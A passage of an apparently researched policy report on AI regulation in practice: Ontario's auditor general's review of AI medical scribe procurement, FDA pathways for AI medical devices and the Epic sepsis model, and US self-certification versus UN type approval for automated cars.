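The pass mark was 371, and no criterion had a minimum score. A vendor could score zero for accuracy, security and controlling bias and still be approved with up to 407 points. A vendor with no presence in Ontario would have needed full marks on every other criterion. Willingness to sign the agency's contract unchanged was worth more than twice as many points as accurate notes.

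Supply Ontario rejected the auditors' recommendation to give more weight to security, privacy, bias and accuracy in future AI purchases. It said its mandatory and scored criteria together weighted them appropriately. This is somewhat convincing for privacy and security, which together carried more than 40 per cent of the points, but much less so for accuracy. Part of the "clinical format" score depended on whether vendors monitored and improved their accuracy, but only the 20-point criterion assessed what the products wrote. The agency accepted the other half of the recommendation and promised to set minimum scores in future.

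The province also relied on the vendors' own word for much of the evidence on security. All 20 vendors declared that they had the necessary documents, but 11 had supplied none of the outside security reports or certificates that the agency had listed, and five had supplied no assessments of security threats and privacy risks. Because the bidding rules let vendors give a date for sending documents later, a missing report doesn't prove that a product was insecure, but the province approved the product without seeing that evidence.

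Danyaal Raza and Sheryl Spithoff, two family doctors who use scribes, consider this reliance on vendors the most important finding in the audit. In Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run*, they point out that doctors had been assured the approved products met provincial requirements. Vescera (2026) reported in *Medical transcription tool approved by Ontario linked to AI-generated news website* that one approved vendor's website carried testimonials from doctors who appear not to exist.

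### Two simulated consultations

For the accuracy score, Supply Ontario sent every vendor the same two recordings of simulated consultations. The vendors ran them through their scribes and sent back the notes. Medical professionals from OntarioMD and the provincial agency Ontario Health then compared each note with the conversation.

The scribes from all 20 approved vendors had at least one kind of problem. Nine invented content, including referrals for therapy, blood tests that nobody had ordered, and the statement "no masses found". Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Seventeen missed key details of the patient's mental health in at least one of the two notes, and six did so in both. Some accounts of the audit therefore give the share of products that left things out as 85 per cent, and others as 30 per cent.

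These figures are shares of products, so they don't measure how likely an error is in a particular patient's note. Each product generated only two notes. Because every scribe was given the same recordings, the twelve wrong drugs could all come from a single name that was hard to make out, in which case they reflect one shared weakness. The auditors also do not say how difficult the conversations were compared with an ordinary appointment.

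The test could also have made the products look better than they were because vendors produced the notes in their own offices. They signed a statement that they hadn't edited the notes, but they could have run a recording several times and submitted the best result. The auditors found no evidence that any vendor did this. They recommended live demonstrations in future, and Supply Ontario said it would consider them.

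The small sample makes the low weight for accuracy harder to defend. Two recordings showed that the products made clinically important mistakes, but were too few to show how often. The province could have run a larger test before approval, and was well placed to pay for one on behalf of thousands of doctors.

### When the tests took place

AI scribes have improved quickly, so the weight of the findings depends partly on how old the findings are, and published accounts disagree about that. Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026) says the province recommended the 20 products in 2024. The C.D. Howe Institute's summary says the tests came after the procurement and applies the findings to tools in use through summer 2025.

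Neither account fits the official record. The auditors describe the tests as part of the bidding, and Supply Ontario says the approvals took effect on 27 April 2025. Slides from 22 January 2025, in the Alliance for Healthier Communities' *Sustainable Implementation of AI Scribes in Ontario* (2025), describe the list as still in preparation and due by March. Supply Ontario announced the list publicly on 3 June in *Enhancing Patient Care* (2025).

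The tests therefore took place before 27 April 2025. The audit gives no exact date. Heidi Health, an Australian company that did not make the first list, wrote to Canadian clinicians in 2025 that the procurement had begun six months earlier. That suggests a date in late 2024 or early 2025. Some of the confusion may come from a separate OntarioMD pilot with about 150 primary care providers, which ended in June 2024.

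The results were at least a year old when the audit appeared. Will Falk, a consultant quoted by Canadian Healthcare Technology, said it was "not news" that AI scribes of that era invented things, and that newer systems were better. He is probably right that they have improved. But the audit's main criticism is of the decision to approve the scribes, and the people who made that decision had only the older products to judge.

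The list has since grown. Supply Ontario reopened it to new vendors in January 2026, and it now has 29, including Heidi.

### The replies to the audit

Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for procurement, said the errors occurred only during the province's review of the scribes, "not actually in operational use with doctors", according to a Canadian Press report carried by CJME. He also said that doctors always review the notes before making a decision, and that those using scribes save five to seven hours a week.

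The first point correctly describes where the evaluators saw the errors, but the province later approved the products that made them. The auditor general, Shelley Spence, found that her own doctor was using an AI scribe and asked the doctor to check the transcript.

Officials also said that nobody had reported any harm to patients linked to the about 5,000 physicians involved, according to *Double Checking Doctor Notes*, a page by the Ontario law firm Gluckstein. This is some evidence against frequent, obvious injuries, but little evidence against rarer or slower ones, because a patient who receives the wrong treatment after a faulty note may never learn what was in the note, and her next doctor has no reason to suspect that software wrote it. NASA drew too much comfort from safe shuttle flights, where a failure would at least have been obvious to everyone.

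Rare errors matter because there are so many consultations. A national programme run by Canada Health Infoway, a federally funded organisation, offered up to 10,000 primary care clinicians a free one-year AI scribe licence. It had supported more than 11.5 million patient encounters by June 2026. If one finished note in 10,000 contained a serious error that the scribe had introduced and the doctor had missed, there would be 1,150 faulty notes. That rate is hypothetical, as nobody has published a real one for the programme. An average doctor could work for years without noticing a failure that rare.

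### Whether doctors catch the errors

The defence of scribes therefore depends mostly on doctors reviewing the notes. Falk said that "every serious deployment assumes clinician review", and the profession's leaders agree. Bolu Ogunyemi, the president of the Canadian Medical Association, compared checking a scribe's note to checking a medical student's (Glauser, 2026, *AI Scribes Move Quickly Into Canadian Care Settings*). Regulators hold the doctor responsible for the final note, no matter who or what drafted it.

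OntarioMD's guidelines told doctors to review the notes, but the approved systems did not make doctors confirm that they had done so. The province was therefore relying on a safeguard without any record of whether people were using it. The auditors recommended adding a confirmation step, and Supply Ontario agreed to work with vendors on whether this was feasible for future purchases.

A confirmation button would create a record, but perhaps a misleading one, because doctors could come to click it as automatically as people approve a coding agent's commands. Doctors were present at the conversation, which gives them an advantage over the testers who let most dangerous commands through. A doctor who prescribed one drug and sees another in the note has a good chance of noticing, at least if she reads the note soon after the visit.

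Omissions are harder to catch than errors like a wrong drug, because a note that leaves out a patient's remark about low mood still reads well. To notice the omission, the doctor has to remember what the patient said, possibly after a dozen other appointments. Missing mental-health details were also the most common problem in the province's test.

Glauser interviewed doctors who had found errors in their own notes. Nihal Haque, a geriatrician in Toronto, corrected one that placed a patient from Iran in Iraq and another that listed a patient who had two alcoholic drinks a week as a non-drinker. He always reviews the output and considers the tool highly accurate. Ian Pun, a family doctor who built his own scribe, said it doesn't hallucinate when told to use only the transcript, and called the idea that it does "a perpetual myth".

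Haque's corrections show that review can catch errors, but not how many it misses, because a doctor can list only the mistakes she noticed. The province could measure the misses by planting errors, including some omissions, in practice notes and counting how many the doctors correct at the end of a normal clinic. Anthropic tested programmers in much the same way with its planted commands.

Some doctors have also learned from small, visible errors to work more carefully. Henry Li, an emergency physician in Edmonton who helped develop a scribe for Alberta's health service, often repeats key details aloud in case the software missed them the first time. Ogunyemi has heard of colleagues who spell out drug names or give both the brand and generic names. These habits fit the hopeful theory that people learn where a tool is weak from its frequent minor failures. But they are the habits of a few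 interested doctors, some of whom build the software themselves.

Supply Ontario's privacy rules say that once a doctor has reviewed a note and moved it into the patient's file, the scribe should destroy its copy and related personal information, presumably including the recording. This protects patients if someone breaks into the vendor's systems, but it also removes the best evidence of what was said. An error the doctor misses during the review may therefore be impossible to prove later.

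### How much time scribes save

The benefits of scribes are better documented than their errors, though estimates of the time saved vary with the method. In OntarioMD's pilot, doctors reported saving nearly four hours a week on administrative work, and laboratory tests found that scribes cut documentation time by 70 to 90 per cent. Glauser cites a study of five American academic medical centres that associated scribes with 16 fewer minutes of documentation for every eight hours of patient care. That is an hour and twenty minutes over 40 hours with patients, about a third of what the Ontario doctors reported and far less than the minister's figure. The settings differ, and people are also poor at estimating how long they spend on tasks they dislike.

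*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac, Turner and colleagues, NEJM AI, 2025) reports a similarly modest result from a randomised trial. The trial assigned 238 outpatient physicians in 14 specialties to one of two AI scribes or to their usual way of working. Physicians using Nabla cut their time writing notes by 9.5 per cent compared with the control group, while those using Microsoft's DAX Copilot showed no significant change. Both groups used their scribe in only about a third of visits, so the saving could be larger for someone who used it all day. Physicians also reported occasional clinically significant inaccuracies.

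Doctors may value the relief from strain more than the time saved. An independent evaluation of the Infoway programme found that about 80 per cent of clinicians reported a significantly lower mental load, and about the same share felt more engaged with their patients. In another study that Glauser cites, the share of 263 American physicians with burnout fell from 51.9 to 38.8 per cent after 30 days with a scribe. This before-and-after comparison can't separate the scribe's effect from the novelty of a new tool or an easier month at work, but the 13-percentage-point fall is large and matches what doctors say in interviews. Haque can now look at his patients instead of his laptop, and he gets home half an hour earlier.

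Patients gain too, because a doctor who is less exhausted and listening properly may pick up a symptom she would have missed while typing. If so, a scribe that makes some errors in the notes could still improve care overall.

An AI scribe's errors should be compared with those in the notes doctors write themselves. Bell, Delbanco and colleagues (2020) surveyed patients at three American health systems who had read their own medical notes. About 21 per cent of nearly 23,000 respondents reported a mistake, and 42 per cent of those considered it serious. This figure can't be compared directly with Ontario's test of two notes per product, because it covers a year of notes per person and patients can be wrong about what counts as a mistake. But it does show that medical records weren't error-free when doctors wrote the notes themselves.

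Doctors and AI may also make different kinds of errors. A tired doctor tends to leave things out or copy forward an old entry, but has less reason to describe an examination that never happened. A language model can describe one because notes of that type usually include it. A later reader who knows the usual weaknesses of doctors' notes may not watch for invented examinations.

Doctors have to review AI notes carefully enough to protect patients but quickly enough to still save time. Suppose a doctor sees 20 patients in eight hours and spends one minute checking each note. Skipping the checks would save her another 20 minutes, more than the scribe saved in the study of five medical centres. Of the Infoway clinicians who saved time, about half spent it on other clinical or administrative tasks and about a fifth on seeing more patients. Careful review is harder to keep up when a clinic fills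 the saved time with appointments.

Doctors get most of the relief from AI scribes, but patients bear most of the medical risk, so patients need a real choice about whether to consent. Ogunyemi says about one patient in 20 at his clinic opts out, and Li tells patients that refusing won't affect their care. But a participant in the C.D. Howe Institute's meeting described a physician who had declined to see a patient because the patient did not want a scribe. Pettigrew and Longhurst (2026), in *Patients should say no to AI “scribes” in Canadian health care*, argue that the systems introduce significant risks. The Ontario Medical Association's *Less typing, more focus on patient care* (2026) promotes them as a way to give doctors more time for patients.

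### Unapproved tools in government and hospitals

The audit also examined how Ontario's civil servants use AI. Microsoft Copilot Chat was the only generative AI website with official approval, and it accounted for just 6 per cent of staff use of such sites between April and August 2025. About 12,000 staff visited some 400 AI websites over those months, and a Microsoft security tool rated 244 of the sites as unsafe. Only 1,800 of the province's 55,000 staff had completed its training on responsible use.

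Crawford disputed this as well, saying that "Co-Pilot is the product the public servants use". The auditors' figures came from his own ministry's monitoring. The ministry has since blocked high-risk sites and says Copilot has about 23,000 users a month, a number the auditors have not checked.

The ministry could not see whether staff had uploaded personal information to the websites they visited, so the visits don't by themselves show a leak. A hospital breach described in the audit shows the risk more clearly. In September 2024, an unapproved AI transcription tool that a former staff member had used recorded a meeting where people discussed patients, and automatically sent the notes to current and former staff. In this simplest form of carry-over, an ordinary way of taking minutes entered a hospital without anyone assessing it for use there.

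Doctors can also choose to bring in general-purpose tools. Pun sometimes uses ChatGPT to write a clinical note because it can be more accurate and comprehensive than the model on his own computer. He first runs a program that removes identifying details from the transcript. This helps protect privacy, but no procurement test covers the note ChatGPT writes.

Falk worries that harsh criticism of the official programme will push more clinicians towards consumer tools. The risk is real, because even a good approved list doesn't help if clinicians ignore it. When Ontario turned Heidi down, the company claimed to support 1.5 million Canadian consultations a month. The risk is also a reason to make approval more rigorous, since a doctor who chooses a listed product because the province has vetted it may check its notes less closely than those of a chatbot she found herself.

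Later buyers have already done some of this. The Infoway programme drew on Ontario's work but had an outside advisory group set the requirements and take part in vendor testing and live demonstrations. Supply Ontario is now to lead a larger purchase, a provincewide system for primary care records, and Raza and Spithoff want it to apply the lessons of the scribe programme before bidding begins. If the agency again accepts vendors' declarations in place of evidence, it will be buying the system that holds every patient's notes the same way it bought what it regarded as office software.

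## Medical device approval in the United States and the Epic sepsis model

In the United States, the FDA can demand evidence before anyone sells a medical device. Whether software counts as a device depends largely on what its maker says it is for. Software that doesn't count needs no approval, even if a hospital relies on it. The Epic sepsis model, which warns doctors of a life-threatening reaction to infection, was released without FDA review and reached hundreds of hospitals.

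### How the FDA decides what evidence a device needs

The FDA first considers a product's intended use, meaning the purpose for which its maker sells it. A product is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. An activity tracker is therefore a device if it is sold to detect an irregular heartbeat, but not if it is sold for fitness.

The FDA then sorts devices by risk into three classes. Class I holds the simplest products, such as bandages, and most need no review before sale. Class II devices pose moderate risk and often have to meet extra requirements, such as performance tests. Class III holds the devices with the highest risk, such as implants that keep a patient alive.

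A device's route to approval depends on its class and on whether a similar device is already on the market. Most AI devices take the 510(k) route, named after a section of the law, in which the maker shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to an earlier device, called the predicate. The new device must have the same intended use, but it may use different technology if the differences raise no new kinds of safety question. According to *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a guide by the consultancy IntuitionLabs, the FDA usually decides within 90 days of review time, though the median AI device cleared in 2025 took 142 days from submission to clearance.

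A new kind of low- or moderate-risk device has no predicate, so its maker can request a De Novo classification. The maker must show that the device is reasonably safe and effective in its own right. The FDA aims to decide within 150 review days. Once authorised, the device can serve as a predicate for others. Class III devices generally need premarket approval, the most demanding route, which usually requires clinical evidence.

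The FDA's public list of AI devices had 1,614 entries after its September 2026 update. IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI Medical Device Authorization Pathways* sorts them by route:

| Route | What the maker must show | AI devices | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | Equivalence to a device already on the market | 1,553 | 96.2% |
| De Novo | Reasonable safety and effectiveness of a new kind of device | 40 | 2.5% |
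| Premarket approval | Safety and effectiveness of a high-risk device, usually from clinical studies | 21 | 1.3% |

Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) argue in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* that the 510(k) route passes gaps in evidence down a chain of predicates. If nobody tested the first device thoroughly, showing that a second device is equivalent to it proves little, and a third may then rely on the second. NASA's reviews before the Challenger accident had a similar weakness, because reviewers compared new damage with damage they had already accepted. The parallel is partial, since the FDA requires some testing for 510(k) clearance.

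### Updates agreed in advance

A maker may want to retrain an AI model after the FDA has authorised it, but a significant change to a device normally needs a new submission. In a predetermined change control plan, the maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will carry out and test them, and how they could affect the device. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. The maker can then release updates covered by the plan without a new submission.

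The maker of a scan-reading tool might, for instance, plan to retrain it on images from new scanners and promise to release each version only if it passes a fixed accuracy test. The plan would not cover training the tool to detect a new disease. Such a plan gives medical software some of the speed of ordinary software, but the maker has to specify the test before it knows the result. The FDA completed its guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024, and IntuitionLabs cites a count in which 30 of the 295 AI devices cleared in 2025 had such a plan.

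### What Congress excluded in 2016

The 21st Century Cures Act, enacted in December 2016, removed five kinds of software from the definition of a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), a set of slides, lists them as administrative support for health care facilities, encouragement of a healthy lifestyle, electronic patient records, the storage and display of data, and some clinical decision support. A company that describes its AI scribe purely as a way to reduce paperwork has an obvious reason to claim the first exclusion.

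Clinical decision support is software that helps a doctor choose a diagnosis or treatment. It escapes device regulation only if it meets four criteria:

1. It does not analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or published guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
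4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets these criteria. A single blood glucose result is medical information, for example, but readings from a continuous glucose monitor form a pattern, so software that analyses them is a device. Software that advises patients instead of professionals is also a device. The guidance is not legally binding, but makers can use it to see where the FDA intends to enforce the law.

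The FDA revised the guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January with a minor correction. The largest change concerns the third criterion. The 2022 version treated software as a device if it gave one specific answer instead of a list of options. Under the new version, software that gives a specific output or directive still fails the criterion and is legally a device, but the FDA will not enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other three criteria. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) calls the changes to this criterion significant and "a bit confusing".

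FDA Commissioner Marty Makary said the revision was meant to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) says that many existing policies remain and that the revision is not a fundamental deregulation. But JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* reports that the FDA also withdrew separate guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software the day after the first release.

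The fourth criterion makes the doctor's review the main safeguard. The FDA recommends that makers meet it by explaining in plain language what data the software needs, how they developed and validated it, and what is unknown about a particular patient. The agency also warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion. But the criterion concerns whether the software enables a doctor to review its reasoning, and she might not review it. The FDA says developers may sometimes need usability tests, but it does not ask for a general measurement of how many wrong recommendations doctors catch. Anthropic gathered this kind of evidence by planting dangerous commands.

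### One heart-risk model with two purposes

An FDA example shows how a stated purpose can bring a model under regulation. The software estimates a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events, such as a heart attack, from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and one blood test. It fails the third criterion because it gives a doctor a single answer, but the FDA does not intend to regulate it because it meets the other criteria and only one answer is clinically appropriate.

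If the maker offers software with the same functions to predict an event in the next 24 hours, the FDA will regulate it. The software fails the fourth criterion because, unlike a doctor planning long-term care, a doctor who learns that a patient may have a heart attack tonight probably doesn't have time to look at the inputs and question the estimate.

This distinction is sensible because the FDA regulates the use in which a person is least able to catch an error. But decisions made slowly can also be serious. If the long-term model wrongly rates a patient as low risk, she may go without treatment for years. If she then has a heart attack, neither she nor her doctor may ever trace it to the software.

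### How hospitals came to use the Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems supplies electronic records software to many American hospitals. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018. The model scored each patient every 15 minutes and could alert staff when the score passed a threshold. It used 50 variables, including vital signs, laboratory results and medication orders, according to the company in Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*.

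Hospitals had good reasons to want the Epic sepsis model. Sepsis is a leading cause of death among hospital patients, early treatment saves lives, and international guidelines strongly recommend screening. The model was also convenient because it worked inside the records system staff already had open.

An investigation by the health news site STAT found that Epic had paid health systems up to $1 million for adopting its predictive algorithms, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds*. The payments came through an "honor roll" programme that began in 2017. They covered Epic's algorithms in general, so they don't show how many hospitals chose the sepsis model for the money.

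The model eventually reached more than half of American hospitals, according to Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. For much of that time, the FDA's position on such software was provisional. It published draft guidance in 2017 and 2019 and its first final version in September 2022. The 2026 guidance explicitly classifies software that detects sepsis and sounds an alert as a device, because it gives a specific output and supports an urgent decision.

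### The Michigan test

The best-known independent test of the first version came three years after its release. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) examined 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays, about 7 per cent.

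The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases, or 67 per cent, but generated alerts in 6,971 stays, 18 per cent of the total. Only about one in eight of the stays with alerts involved sepsis. The model's area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63, meaning that it had a 63 per cent chance of giving a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scoring would give an AUC of 0.5.

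An alert is most useful when the doctor has not already acted. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics. There were about 38 hospital stays with alerts for every patient whose treatment an alert might have sped up. Staff who see that many unhelpful alerts may start to ignore them.

Wong and colleagues say one likely reason for the first version's poor results is that it used antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors often order antibiotics because they suspect sepsis. If the order raises the patient's score, the model appears to predict a diagnosis that the doctor has already begun to make.

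In University of Michigan Engineering's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), the computer scientist Jenna Wiens broadens this argument. She suspects that some of the model's data reflect doctors' suspicions of sepsis, since patients tend to get blood cultures and antibiotics only after symptoms appear. Such data can make a model look accurate in a study, but they arrive too late to help anyone start treatment earlier. A developer who checks only that the model predicts sepsis in old records would miss this fault, because finding it requires checking what the doctor already knew when the alert came.

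### Epic's reply and its second version

Epic said the Michigan analysis did not account for the tuning the model required, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. But Michigan had used a threshold within Epic's suggested range, so the results reflect how a hospital could reasonably have used the model. If the model was unreliable without local tuning, hospitals also needed to test it locally to know whether the tuning had worked.

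Epic and the University of Michigan researchers also defined sepsis differently. In the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic "isn't wrong in their analysis" but defined sepsis using billing codes, which he considers too imprecise to be clinically meaningful. Hospitals assign these codes for payment, and they are a poor guide to the hour a patient became ill.

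An Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that sepsis deaths had fallen by 22 per cent after Prisma Health, a hospital group, started using the model, and that Yale had found a 7 per cent fall. These results matter more to patients than an AUC does. But hospitals often train staff and change routines when they introduce an alert, so a fall in deaths does not by itself show that the model predicted sepsis well.

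In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which hospitals can tune on their own patients' records. *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the new version adopted an international consensus definition of sepsis. Epic also changed the data that the model uses. Wong and colleagues tested the second version on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version, and it did better at every site.

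The new model still raises many false alarms. When the researchers set it to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, 13 to 26 per cent of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis that would begin within 12 hours. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that the new model's AUC was 0.86 when each hospital stay was judged as a whole, but 0.62 when each prediction was judged separately, with about 24 false alerts for every true one.

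Doctors' decisions also affect the measurement. Wong and colleagues identified suspected infection partly from orders for antibiotics and cultures, so a patient whose sepsis nobody treated would not count as a missed case.

The four health systems needed thresholds ranging from 14 to 37, on a scale of 0 to 100, to catch the same share of cases. Wong and colleagues therefore advise every hospital to test the model on its own patients rather than rely on a single test by Epic.

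Epic told the researchers that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using the second version in August 2025. More than 100 organisations were still using the first, four years after the Michigan study and three years after Epic released the replacement.

### Whether the case supports slow adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor cite this sepsis tool to argue that AI spreads slowly where errors are dangerous. But despite its poor predictions, it spread to most hospitals before the major independent tests appeared.

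They have a reasonable reply because the first version was a form of logistic regression, one of the old statistical methods that they say organisations still rely on for such predictions. It also only advised doctors, which limits the harm a wrong score could do.

The case is therefore poor evidence that high stakes keep untested software out of medicine. Wong and colleagues write that health systems commonly introduce sepsis tools without validating them internally. Hospitals adopted this one quickly because it came with a records system they already had and because no regulator prevented it. This resembles carry-over from ordinary software, because a supplier added a medical judgement to an administrative product. It does not show that hospitals had become less careful about testing predictive software, since many may never have routinely tested it.

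### How much evidence authorised devices have

By IntuitionLabs' count, the FDA's list of AI devices has 42 authorisations from 1995 to 2015, 235 from 2024 and 335 from 2025. About three-quarters of the devices are for radiology. The FDA warns that the list is incomplete, because the agency compiles it by searching public documents for AI-related terms.

Abulibdeh and colleagues searched for trials of the 1,357 devices authorised by 5 December 2025 and linked only 34 devices to a registered clinical trial. Only three of these had a trial that mainly measured an outcome that matters directly to patients, such as death or serious illness. Most of the other trials mainly tested how accurately the device made a diagnosis or took a measurement.

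These counts probably understate the evidence. The search for trials relied on registration numbers in the FDA's public summaries, so it would miss any trial the summaries did not mention. Makers can also submit studies they never publish. A patient-outcome trial is not always necessary, either. If a tool only measures a tumour on a scan, for example, a good comparison with expert measurements may be enough.

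A broader definition of evidence gives a much higher figure. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that 505 of 903 AI devices, or 56 per cent, had a reported clinical performance study. Another 218 had none, and for the remaining 180 the public information did not show whether there was one.

Two studies have examined whether this evidence is linked to recalls, in which a maker corrects or withdraws a faulty product. Ren and colleagues found that 2.6 per cent of devices with a clinical study had been recalled, compared with 7.8 per cent of those without one and 7.2 per cent of those with missing information. The gap was much less certain after they adjusted for other differences between the devices. For a typical radiology device, they estimated the chance of a recall within a year at 3.7 per cent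 with a clinical study and 4.9 per cent without, with widely overlapping ranges of uncertainty. Recalls were much more clearly linked to whether a device included hardware.

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found a stronger association between a lack of reported validation and recalls. Of 950 devices, 60 had been recalled, some of them several times. After adjustment for company type, year and medical specialty, the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported validation. About 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for 510(k) devices in general. Better testing before sale might have caught faults that appeared so early.

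Recalls are an imperfect measure of safety, because somebody has to notice a fault first. Publicly traded companies made 53 per cent of the devices in Lee and colleagues' study but accounted for 92 per cent of the recalls. The researchers suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too soon. The companies' products may also have more users, who find more faults. These figures exclude software that never went through the FDA.

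The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* reports that, as of September 2026, the FDA had not authorised any device that uses generative AI. The FDA has asked for public comments on how to regulate such devices and received hundreds from patients, hospitals and companies, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026).

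### When waiting costs lives

Delaying a tool that works can also kill, because patients who could have benefited from it die while its maker gathers evidence, and nobody can identify them afterwards. A regulator is more likely to be blamed for approving a harmful product than for holding back a useful one, which gives it a reason to be too cautious. High costs may also stop small companies from developing useful tools.

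The Epic model provides some evidence for this view. ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* describes a randomised trial with 598 emergency patients between August and December 2019. Doctors saw the model's alerts for 285 patients, while the system silenced them for the other 313. The alert group received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours in the other group, and spent more of the next 28 days out of hospital. In 2024 Epic also cited research in which its model reduced the odds of dying from sepsis by 44 per cent, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Accuracy of Epic’s sepsis model faces scrutiny*.

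The trial tested the same version that had performed so poorly in Michigan. The two results are compatible, because a model that misses many cases can still prompt faster treatment in the cases it catches, especially in a busy emergency department. If a regulator had banned the model for its low AUC, some patients in that department might have been treated later. But one small trial does not show that the model helped at the hundreds of other hospitals that used it.

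Whether it is worth delaying a tool to test it depends on how long hospitals would otherwise keep a bad one. Suppose a new alert would save 500 lives a year if it works and cause 200 deaths a year if it does not, because false alarms draw staff away from other patients. A one-year test would reveal which is true. If hospitals would otherwise keep a harmful alert for ten years, testing first saves lives on average when the alert has less than an 80 per cent chance of working. If they would drop it after a year, that chance must be below about 29 per cent. These numbers are invented, but hospitals' continued use of Epic's first version suggests that they can be slow to replace a tool.

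Testing does not always require such a long delay. The randomised trial took about five months, and nearly half of its patients had the benefit of the alerts during that time. The 510(k) route is also not especially slow, so the argument about delay applies more to premarket approval, which few AI devices need.

Lee and colleagues suggest a compromise in which FDA clearances would expire after a limited time unless the maker produced evidence confirming that its device worked. Patients could benefit from a promising tool early, and a weak one would not stay on the market by default. The FDA could apply this rule only to products that companies submit for clearance, and Epic did not submit its first sepsis model before releasing it.

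## Driver assistance and robotaxis: Tesla, Waymo and the rules for cars

In the United States, a new car can be sold without federal approval, whereas a new pacemaker needs the FDA's permission. The carmaker itself certifies that the car meets federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can step in later if the car breaks a standard or turns out to be dangerous. In most other countries, a government authority has to approve the model before it goes on sale. Tesla and Waymo both developed automated driving under the American rules but put it on the road in very different ways.

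### Self-certification and type approval

The American system dates from a 1966 law. Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards cover equipment such as brakes, lights and seat belts, and manufacturers certify that their own vehicles comply. They can choose their own tests, provided they take reasonable care. NHTSA's *Recommended Best Practices for Importers of Motor Vehicles and Motor Vehicle Equipment* explains that the agency does not certify vehicles, and that self-certification avoids the cost and delay of "lengthy, government-mandated testing". NHTSA has tested a selection of vehicles for compliance since 1968.

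The law also covers defects that break no standard. A maker that discovers a safety defect must report it and repair it free of charge. If NHTSA suspects a defect, it opens a preliminary evaluation and may then move to an engineering analysis. It must take this second step before it can seek a recall (Chakraborty 2026, *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*). NHTSA can order a recall, though makers usually agree to one first. Regulation of automated driving depends heavily on these powers, because no federal standard tests how well a car drives itself.

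Type approval, by contrast, requires a government authority to approve a new type of car before it is sold. Under a 1958 United Nations agreement, which covers the European Union, Britain and Japan among others, the maker submits a sample to a national authority. A testing organisation examines it, the authority checks that the factory can keep building cars to the same design, and the other countries then accept the approval. UN rules also require makers to have a system for managing software updates. The authority must review any update that changes an approved feature, whereas in the United States a maker can send the same update without prior approval.

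The American Automotive Policy Council, which lobbies for American carmakers, calls the UN system "verify-but-trust" and the American system "trust-but verify". It says many makers find the American system stricter because NHTSA can pick any new vehicle for testing, so they build their cars to exceed the requirements by some margin. That is plausible for brakes, which can be tested against a required stopping distance, but less so for driving software when there is no standard to test it against.

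Approval before sale can also fail. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests in Europe and the United States because their software detected the laboratory test and cut emissions only while it ran. Researchers exposed the cheating by measuring the exhaust on the road. In aviation, the regulator also requires approval before sale but delegates much of the checking to the manufacturer's employees.

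UN rules already cover some automated driving. Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, lets a car drive itself in a motorway lane while the driver looks away. Regulation 171, in force since 2024, covers systems that steer while the driver supervises, and requires the manufacturer to show that the car keeps the driver engaged. A UN working group has drafted a broader regulation for driverless systems, with a vote planned for June 2026. The draft would require a safety case, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, tests, and reports on performance after launch. A UN regulation takes at least six months to come into force after a vote, so this one could apply from around the start of 2027 at the earliest.

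In the United States, NHTSA has proposed changing its standards to allow vehicles designed without human controls, but the existing standards stay in force until it finishes, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Aiming Sell Cybercab Robotaxis by End of Year Despite Federal Probe* (2026). Meanwhile, a manufacturer can apply for an exemption covering up to 2,500 vehicles a year. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill proposed in the House of Representatives in early 2026, would raise that limit to 90,000 and require a safety case for automated driving.

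### What the engineering standards ask for

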